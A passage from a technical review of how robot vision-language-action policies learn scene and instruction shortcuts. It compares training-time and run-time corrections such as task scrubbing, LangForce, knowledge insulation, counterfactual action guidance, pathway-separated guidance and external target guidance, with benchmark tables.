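| Real robot, cup colour, SmolVLA | 0 → 2.5 | 77.5 → 95 | 95 → 95 |
| Real robot, cup colour and background, SmolVLA | 27.5 → 0 | 47.5 → 92.5 | 100 → 97.5 |
| Real robot, cup colour and background, SmolVLA-V1 | 100 → 0 | 0 → 100 | 100 → 97.5 |

Scrubbing eliminated the shortcut in most of these cases. The main exception was π0.5 with the viewpoint cue, where the model from one of three training runs still took the shortcut about 90% of the time. SmolVLA improved greatly with the viewpoint cue even though it had not been taking the shortcut, so scrubbing must also have corrected some other weakness in handling unfamiliar combinations.

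A new classifier trained after scrubbing could still identify the task from the image features, which supports Gerigk and colleagues' view that scrubbing makes the cue unstable rather than removing it. They also tried a simpler penalty that reduced the action tokens' attention to the image, but π0 still took the viewpoint shortcut in 68% of trials and succeeded in only 3%.

They chose w separately for each model and test, partly based on success when the cue and the instruction conflicted. That choice can't be made from the original recordings alone, and anyone who has conflicting examples could train on them directly. The method also needs a task label for every recording, and all the tests involve just two tasks.

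The bowls and targets stayed in their training positions, so the results also can't rule out that scrubbing replaced the viewpoint shortcut with the instruction shortcut.

### Rewarding actions that depend on the instruction

Lian and colleagues developed LangForce to make the policy's actions more informative about the instruction. In theory, it increases this quantity:

log [π(A | o, l) / p(A | o)] = log p(l | A, o) − log p(l | o)

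As before, o does not include the instruction. The left-hand side measures how much the instruction changes the probability of an action. If a request for the bowl raises the probability of reaching for it from 5% to 50%, the ratio is 10. If the policy ignores the request, the ratio is 1 and its logarithm is zero.

To estimate these probabilities, Lian and colleagues add 64 tokens that summarize the input for the action module. They then run the network twice on each example. In one run, the summary tokens come before the instruction. Each token can use only earlier ones, so this summary depends on the image alone. In the other run, they come after the instruction and can use both. The training error is

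L = 0.7 L_both + 0.3 L_image − 0.1 R

R = log p(l | o, q_image) − log p(l | o)

L_both and L_image are the movement errors from the two runs. The image-only summary, q_image, stands in for the action. L_image trains only the action module, so it doesn't train the vision-language model to use the shortcut.

The method may work, but its derivation doesn't fully explain why, because the formula for R does not quite match the theory. An image-only summary contains no information about the action beyond what is in the image. Training also treats the subtracted term as a constant, so R only rewards the network for predicting the instruction from the image, which is close to what a scene shortcut requires.

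On SIMPLER, average success rose from 55.2% to 66.5%. Adding the summary tokens alone gave 57.5%, and adding an objective to predict the instruction from the image gave 56.9%, so neither accounts for most of the gain. On RoboCasa, success rose from 47.8% to 52.6%. On LIBERO's Goal suite, where the policy needs the instruction, success rose from 97.4% to 99.4%, though the high starting rate left little room for improvement.

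On a real arm, LangForce picked up and placed the requested vegetable in 97 of 120 trials, against 71 for the same model with ordinary training. With a red block, a colour held out of the demonstrations, it succeeded in 9 of 30 trials, against 2 for the ordinary model and 7 for π0.5. These success rates don't measure how often the arm went to a wrong object, with or without the correction.

Lian and colleagues also report that LangForce makes the Goal suite's instructions harder to predict from the image, and they interpret this as less overconfidence. However, both models' uncertainty exceeds 12 bits per token, while ten equally common instructions carry only 3.3 bits of uncertainty per whole instruction. Both models predicted the instructions too poorly for the comparison to show overconfidence.

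### Protecting what the vision-language model knows

A policy can follow "fetch the mug" only if it still links the word "mug" to the object, and robot training can damage that link. π0's action module starts from random values, and its early errors in training also change the attached vision-language model. *Knowledge Insulating Vision-Language-Action Models* (Driess, Springenberg and colleagues, 2025) shows a resulting failure in which π0 is told to put a spoon in a bin but picks up a piece of trash instead.

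Knowledge insulation lets the action module use the vision-language model's features but stops the module's gradient from changing that model. The vision-language model learns about movement by predicting actions as tokens, much as it predicts words, and continues to train on images and text. When the robot runs, only the action module generates the movement, so control stays fast.

Driess and colleagues found that an alternative, freezing the vision-language model, fails because a model trained only on web data lacks features needed for control. Policies built on a frozen model scored 0% on some tasks. Chen and colleagues could keep the language model fixed in their ECT experiments because π0.5 had already undergone extensive robot training and its vision encoder continued to learn.

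Stopping the gradient made policies follow instructions more reliably than π0 did. Continuing to train on images and text also helped, sometimes so much that stopping the gradient made little further difference. Results from π0-FAST also hint that the image-and-text training matters. Zhang and colleagues found that the model's attention no longer followed a named object when the object moved. π0-FAST has no separate action module that could have caused this, but like π0, it was trained only on robot data.

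Knowledge insulation adds about 20% to the computation for each training step, but π0 needed 7.5 times as many steps to reach similar performance on a table-clearing task. Driess and colleagues acknowledge that their policies still sometimes ignore instructions, and they suspect that correlations in the training data are the cause. Preserving the meaning of "mug" does not help if a policy can reproduce the actions in every recording without using the word. π0.5 was an early example of the same general approach, and it still took shortcuts after fine-tuning on LIBERO.

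### What developers report about newer policies

*π0.7* (2026) describes Physical Intelligence's tests of instructions that contradict the model's training data. In that data, robots clearing a table put rubbish in a trash bin and dishes in a separate dish bin. In the test, the robot was told to do the reverse, and π0.7 did significantly better than π0.5 and π0.6. This is a fairly strict counterfactual test because the training data included both kinds of object and both bins.

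In a second test, π0.7 was told to move food from a microwave to a fridge, though the company had collected recordings only of the opposite task. It succeeded only when given a subgoal image, a picture of the desired result that a separate world model generates from the instruction. Its failures with words alone may reflect trouble turning the instruction into a target. They were probably not due to a lack of skill, since the policy could do the task with a picture.

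Physical Intelligence attributes π0.7's flexibility to broad data and detailed prompts, which can include the current subtask, the speed and quality of the recording, and subgoal images. In its announcement, *π0.7* (2026), the company reports that merging all its data sources without these details gave poor results. Many things changed between π0.5 and π0.7, so the results on the reversed tasks don't show which change mattered.

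In outside tests of GR00T N1.7, Chen and colleagues trained the model with mirrored demonstrations from all four LIBERO suites. Position success rose from 1.2% to 38.2% on Spatial but only from 0% to 7.0% on Object. When the request changed on Object, success stayed at about 10%. The official models had each trained on a single suite, so the gains may not come entirely from the mirroring.

### Whether more data helps

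Adding more demonstrations of the same kind has improved generalization little. Chen and colleagues used four times as many LIBERO demonstrations, but the Position and Task scores stayed far below ordinary success. A tenfold increase to 100,000 demonstrations did not improve SmolVLA's grasping of objects scattered across the table. On the real UR5e arm, a policy trained on 100 single-layout demonstrations succeeded in 1 of 50 trials with new positions, and one trained on all 400 succeeded in 3.

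Trial-and-error practice in the training scenes had a similar result. When Chen and colleagues continued π0.5's training with reinforcement learning, rewarding it for completing the original tasks, its success rate during training rose from about 80% to 88%. Without mirrored demonstrations, its Position and Task scores changed by less than 4 percentage points. This is unsurprising because a policy in those scenes earns the same reward whether it looks for the soup or goes to the soup's usual place.

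More varied data seems to help. *π0.7* compares a policy trained without the fifth of the robot data that had the greatest variety of tasks with one trained without a random fifth, so the amount of data was the same. The policy trained without the varied data performed much worse on new short tasks. The experiment did not test whether the policy resisted a misleading cue.

### Matching the correction to the shortcut

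| Method | What it can correct | What it costs | Main gap in the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equivariant Counterfactual Training | Instruction shortcut | Rearranged scenes, with replay in a simulator or new demonstrations | Little change when the request names an object that training never required the policy to distinguish |
| Counterfactual relabelling | Scene shortcut | A large vision-language model and a policy for simple commands | Many wrong labels, and no accuracy check for robot arms |
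| Task scrubbing | Visual cues such as viewpoint and background | Task labels, and tuning for each model | Tests with only two tasks |
| LangForce | Scene shortcut | A second run through part of the network during training | No record of which object the arm chose |
| Knowledge insulation | Lost links between words and objects | About 20% more computation per training step | Correlations in the data remain |

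ECT and relabelling each correct a gap in the data that the other can leave open. In LIBERO's Object suite, a mirrored scene still comes with only one task, so a policy could recognize the scene and ignore the instruction. Relabelling adds instructions to a scene but doesn't move the objects. If the objects always stand in the same places, a policy could still learn a fixed movement for each new instruction.

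Both shortcuts fail during training only if each scene allows several requests and each object appears in several positions. Chen and colleagues' four-layout demonstrations on the real arm met both conditions, with four objects to choose from in every layout. They required no more recordings than the single-layout set, and the only extra work was rearranging the table.

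## Corrections made while the robot is running

Retraining takes demonstrations and computing power that a robot's owner may not have. Some methods instead change how the robot uses a trained policy, without changing the policy's weights. They can help only if the policy already has the skill for the task. Masking showed that π0.5 has this skill for many of the objects it fails to fetch.

### Amplifying the effect of the instruction

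Counterfactual Action Guidance (CAG), by Fang and colleagues, runs the policy twice on the same images, once with the instruction and once without. The difference between the two planned movements estimates the effect of the words, and CAG enlarges it:

A_CAG = A_image + ω(A_both − A_image)

A_image is the action chunk planned from the images alone, A_both is the chunk planned from the images and the instruction, and ω is the guidance scale. With ω = 1, the result is the policy's ordinary movement.

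Suppose the usual mug is on the left and someone asks for the bowl on the right. The policy would move the gripper 4 cm left without the instruction and 1 cm left with it. The instruction shifts the movement 3 cm to the right, which is not enough to change its direction. With ω = 1.5, the shift grows to 4.5 cm and the gripper moves 0.5 cm right.

The same calculation can overshoot. If the policy had already planned a correct movement of 4 cm to the right, the shift would be 8 cm and CAG would lengthen the movement to 8 cm. Fang and colleagues found that high scales make movements less accurate. They settled on a scale of 1.5 for π0 and π0.5, and 3 for OpenVLA-OFT, which depends more on the image.

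The idea comes from image generators, which use a similar formula to make a picture match its caption. Developers usually prepare a generator for this by leaving the caption out of some training examples. Training π0.5 with some instructions left out reduced the share of trials in which it touched the requested object from 39.3% to 9.5% on the CF-Spatial suite, apparently because it learned to rely even more on the image.

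Fang and colleagues therefore obtained A_image in two other ways. The training-free version gives the ordinary policy an empty instruction. The trained version uses a second policy trained on images alone, so running it without an instruction matches how it was trained. The table gives average percentages over LIBERO-CF for the unmodified policy, the training-free version and the trained version, in that order.

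| Policy | Touched the requested object | Completed the requested task | Completed the old task |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 4.7 / 5.8 / 11.3 | 0.4 / 0.9 / 2.1 | 78.6 / 76.3 / 41.0 |
| π0 | 28.8 / 31.9 / 37.3 | 9.6 / 9.6 / 10.4 | 45.0 / 27.6 / 25.8 |
| π0.5 | 30.8 / 40.5 / 46.3 | 13.2 / 16.8 / 21.7 | 60.9 / 43.5 / 36.2 |
| X-VLA | 37.3 / 39.7 / 41.0 | 13.8 / 19.5 / 17.1 | 39.3 / 42.6 / 31.1 |

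CAG was better at stopping the old task than at producing the requested one. With the trained version, π0 completed the old task much less often, but its success on the requested task rose by less than a percentage point. Some of the drop in old-task completions may be due to lost skill. The unmodified π0.5 completed the old task about 93% as often as it touched the old object, and with the trained version this fell to 69%. The arm may sometimes have touched the old object on its way to the requested one, but its movements probably also became less accurate.

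On the real arm, the benefit depended on the kind of request. Fang and colleagues used π0.5 with the trained version and ran ten trials per request. For four requests that named different objects (Sprite, Fanta, mustard and Pringles), attempts at the correct object rose from 33 of 40 trials to all 40. For four that distinguished identical objects by position, such as the left or right cup, they rose only from 18 to 20 of 40. When asked for the left cup, the arm took the middle one in seven of ten trials, down from eight. The paper's text reports a 16.6 percentage point improvement in grounding for the position requests, but its trial counts do not support that figure.

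The results on the position requests suggest that CAG can't amplify a distinction the policy barely makes. In another experiment, Fang and colleagues varied the number of demonstrations of four alternative tasks and counted successes.

| Demonstrations of each alternative task | Without CAG | With CAG |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 of 40 | 8 of 40 |
| 1 | 8 of 40 | 20 of 40 |
| 2 | 22 of 40 | 30 of 40 |

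With no demonstrations, the policy succeeded only at putting a cup on a plate. It never succeeded at the other three tasks, with or without CAG. For a policy with one demonstration, adding a second helped about as much as adding CAG.

### When the instruction is the shortcut

CAG assumes that the instruction moves the arm towards the right object. Under the instruction shortcut, the instruction also moves the arm towards the place where that object was during training, and CAG amplifies that effect too.

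Suppose someone has moved the soup to the right. In π0.5, the image route adds 0.2 to the gripper's rightward velocity, while the direct route, which favours the old place, subtracts 0.3. The velocity would be zero without the instruction and is −0.1 with it, so the gripper moves left. With ω = 1.5, CAG changes the velocity to −0.15, so the gripper moves left faster.

Zhang and colleagues observed this when they applied the training-free version to π0.5 in scenes where two objects had swapped places. Episodes in which the gripper first closed on the soup fell from 21 to 5 out of 50. Most of the other closures were on the butter, which stood where the soup had been in training. For the orange juice, CAG raised correct closures from 14 to 47 out of 50. The same scale can therefore improve results for one object and worsen them for another, depending on which route has more influence.

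### Treating the two routes separately

Pathway-Separated Guidance (PSG), also by Zhang and colleagues, turns their masking experiments into a correction. At each of the ten steps in which π0.5 converts noise into a movement, the program calculates the velocity v as usual and then twice more, with a different route blocked each time:

v_g = v − v(image route blocked)

v_d = v − v(direct route blocked)

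v_PSG = v + a·v_g − b·v_d

The effect of the image route is v_g, and the effect of the direct route is v_d. Zhang and colleagues set a = 5 and b = 1, so PSG amplifies v_g and removes v_d. In the soup example, v_g is 0.2 and v_d is −0.3. The new velocity is −0.1 + 5 × 0.2 + 0.3 = 1.2, so the gripper moves right, towards the soup. PSG does not change the command that opens and closes the gripper.

The table compares π0.5 with and without the two corrections. The Position and Task tests come from LIBERO-PRO. "Reached" means that the requested object was the first one the gripper closed on, or the first it touched in tasks without grasping. All figures are percentages.

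| Test | π0.5 | With training-free CAG | With PSG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position, Object suite: reached | 22.0 | 26.6 | 52.6 |
| Position, Object suite: succeeded | 16.6 | 16.4 | 40.8 |
| Position, three suites: reached | 62.6 | 61.1 | 76.5 |
| Position, three suites: succeeded | 31.7 | 29.6 | 44.7 |
| Task, three suites: succeeded | 29.6 | 32.1 | 34.3 |
| LIBERO-CF, three suites: succeeded | 12.3 | 17.9 | 18.2 |
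| Original LIBERO tasks: succeeded | 96.7 | 87.7 | 95.2 |

PSG's advantage is largest where objects have moved. When only the request changes, as in LIBERO-CF, the two methods succeed about equally often.

CAG also reduced success on the original tasks. Fang and colleagues had reported that CAG preserved this success on the real arm, but they ran only ten trials per task. In Zhang and colleagues' larger test, success on the Long suite fell from 92.4% to 73.0%, and on one task from 70% to 8%. PSG reduced success by only 1.5 percentage points across all four suites.

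The gain from PSG is uneven. In the Position test on the Object suite, the arm correctly reached for the milk in 46 of 50 episodes, up from 0, but it still never reached the BBQ sauce, ketchup or salad dressing. It reached the orange juice every time but completed the task in only seven of those episodes. For targets moved more than 30 cm in the Goal scene, PSG raised the reach rate from 24% to 50%, but the success rate rose only from 6% to 13%.

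Zhang and colleagues chose a and b using some of the tasks and starting states that appear in the table. On Object episodes with none of those tasks or starting states, success rose from 13.9% to 28.2%, a smaller gain than in the headline figures. The choice of a mattered little, since every tested value from 1 to 8 more than doubled the number of correct reaches.

PSG also depends on π0.5's ability to match a name to an object. With π0, which mostly lacks that ability, the arm reached the moved object in 6 of 500 episodes and never completed the task. All the tests were in simulation.

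The extra calculations make planning slower. On one graphics card, each new plan took about 0.25 seconds with PSG, 0.24 with CAG and 0.16 with π0.5 alone. In Fang and colleagues' real-robot set-up, the trained version of CAG nearly doubled memory use, from 8.5 to 16.5 GB, because it keeps a second policy loaded.

### Steering with reworded instructions

Zhan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Stable Language Guidance for Vision–Language–Action Models*, combine a run-time correction with extra training. In training, the policy learns from many paraphrases of each instruction, which another model writes. At run time, their "residual steering" uses a formula of the same form as CAG's:

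s_steered = s(o, ∅) + γ[s(o, l) − s(o, ∅)]

Here, s is the score the policy gives an action, ∅ is an empty instruction, and γ is greater than 1. To justify the formula, Zhan and colleagues treat the score as the sum of a visual part, V(o), and a language part, L(l). The subtraction then cancels the visual part, and the steered score is V(o) + γL(l).

This simplification leaves out grounding, because L(l) has the same effect wherever the named object is, as in the instruction shortcut.

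Their main results are also weak evidence of better instruction-following. Steering without the paraphrase training raised π0.5's average success from 75.9% to 84.4% across nine tests with intact, reworded or damaged instructions. Much of the gain came from tests that don't specify a task, where a policy can succeed by using the scene shortcut. Success rose from 50.1% to 70.5% with a blank instruction and from 46.9% to 69.1% with "do something". On the Goal suite, success with a blank instruction stayed at about 11%, close to guessing.

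The formula can't explain the gain either, because with a blank instruction the two scores are the same and their difference is zero. Zhan and colleagues show separate training curves for the steered versions, so those policies probably differ from the baseline in their weights as well. They also warn that steering can make a robot hesitate when told to "do something", although their results show it succeeding more often.

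Reworded Goal instructions are a better test because the policy needs the words to choose a task. On these instructions, steering alone raised π0.5's success from 75.6% to 76.4%, and adding the paraphrase training raised it to 78.7%. Steering alone raised π0's success from 45.1% to 49.3%, while the paraphrase training alone raised it to 66.8%. Strong steering reduced success, particularly for π0, whose average over the nine tests fell from 67.4% to 51.1% when γ increased from 1.25 to 3.

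In Zhang and colleagues' tests on swapped objects, the complete method reached the target in 78.7% of episodes on average, slightly more than PSG. The gain more likely came from the extra training than from the formula, since CAG uses almost the same formula and did not improve π0.5's average. Varied wording might make it harder for a policy to associate one exact sentence with one place, but neither group tested this.

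### Letting another model find the target

In *Ground, Guide, Act*, Zheng and colleagues use a general-purpose model, GPT-6 Astra, to choose the target instead of leaving the choice to the policy. The model receives the instruction and marks the requested object in images from two cameras. Each mark defines a line from the camera through the object. The two lines rarely meet exactly, so the program takes the midpoint of the shortest segment between them as the object's position. It normally rejects the estimate if that segment is longer than 2.5 cm.

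A conventional controller then moves the gripper above that position, and the policy takes over to grasp and lift. Similarly, the controller does most of the carrying and the policy puts the object down. The general-purpose model can't replace the policy, since it succeeded in only 3.5% of episodes when it controlled the arm directly.

The full system also trains the policy further, so Zheng and colleagues tested the two parts separately in 200 episodes where the request had changed.

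| Version | Lifted the requested object | Lifted the original object | Completed the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 33.0% | 40.0% | 22.5% |
| With further training only | 35.0% | 35.5% | 27.5% |
| With guidance only | 75.5% | 8.5% | 61.0% |
| With both | 81.5% | 2.5% | 73.5% |

Guidance accounts for most of the improvement. The full system also raised the average success rate from 15.3% to 54.4% on single-step tasks with real laboratory glassware.

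However, the extra model also introduces new errors. When Zheng and colleagues used guidance in every episode, without the further training, π0.5's overall success on LIBERO-PRO fell from 55.5% to 52.9%. Guidance helped when objects or requests had changed, but it lowered success on tasks the policy could usually do alone, from 92.5% to 66.0% with reworded instructions and from 81.0% to 50.0% with objects that had a new appearance.

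They solved this with a router that turns guidance on only for test suites where it helped in trial runs. This raised π0.5's overall success rate to 68.0%. But LIBERO-PRO groups its suites by the kind of change, so choosing by suite in effect uses advance knowledge of whether objects have moved. A robot in someone's kitchen would need another way to detect this.

Guidance also needs an accurate estimate of the target's position. The next table covers the 250 episodes in which the router turned guidance on, all run with the further-trained policy.

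| Source of the target's position | Typical horizontal error | Success |
|---|---|---|
| No guidance | – | 33.6% |
| GroundingDINO, an object detector | 9.0 cm | 16.4% |
| Kimi K3 | 22.9 cm | 29.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 2.3 cm | 38.0% |
| GPT-5.6 | 0.6 cm | 60.4% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.2 cm | 73.6% |

The two least accurate sources did worse than no guidance at all.

If the general-purpose model chooses the wrong bowl, the policy may lift that bowl perfectly, as happened when Li and colleagues' vision program made the same mistake. The system's check on grasped objects might not catch the error, because it compares the object in the gripper with a picture of the target saved when the model first chose it, and that picture would show the wrong bowl.

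### What each method assumes and leaves uncorrected

| Method | What it needs | Shortcut it treats | Failure that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAG, trained version | A second policy trained on images alone, and an instruction that moves the arm the right way | Scene shortcut | π0.5 fails 78.3% of LIBERO-CF trials and still completes the old task in 36.2% |
| PSG | Access to the policy's attention, and an image route that finds the object | Mainly the instruction shortcut | π0.5 fails 59.2% of Position episodes on the Object suite |
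| Residual steering with paraphrase training | Retraining | Unclear, because training and steering both changed | The retrained π0.5 fails 45.2% of the same Position episodes |
| External target guidance | An accurate model, calibrated cameras, a controller and a rule for when to help | Both, by choosing the target outside the policy | Without further training, π0.5 fails 39.0% of episodes with a changed request |

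Only the PSG and residual steering figures come from the same test, so the last column is not a ranking.

The right choice also depends on the policy. OpenVLA-OFT responds so little to instructions that even the trained version of CAG raised its success rate on LIBERO-CF to only 2.1%. Zhang and colleagues tested PSG only on π0.5 and π0. External guidance doesn't require the policy to interpret the request. When Zheng and colleagues used the simulator's exact object positions to bring the gripper to the target, all four policies they tested, including OpenVLA-OFT, completed more tasks.
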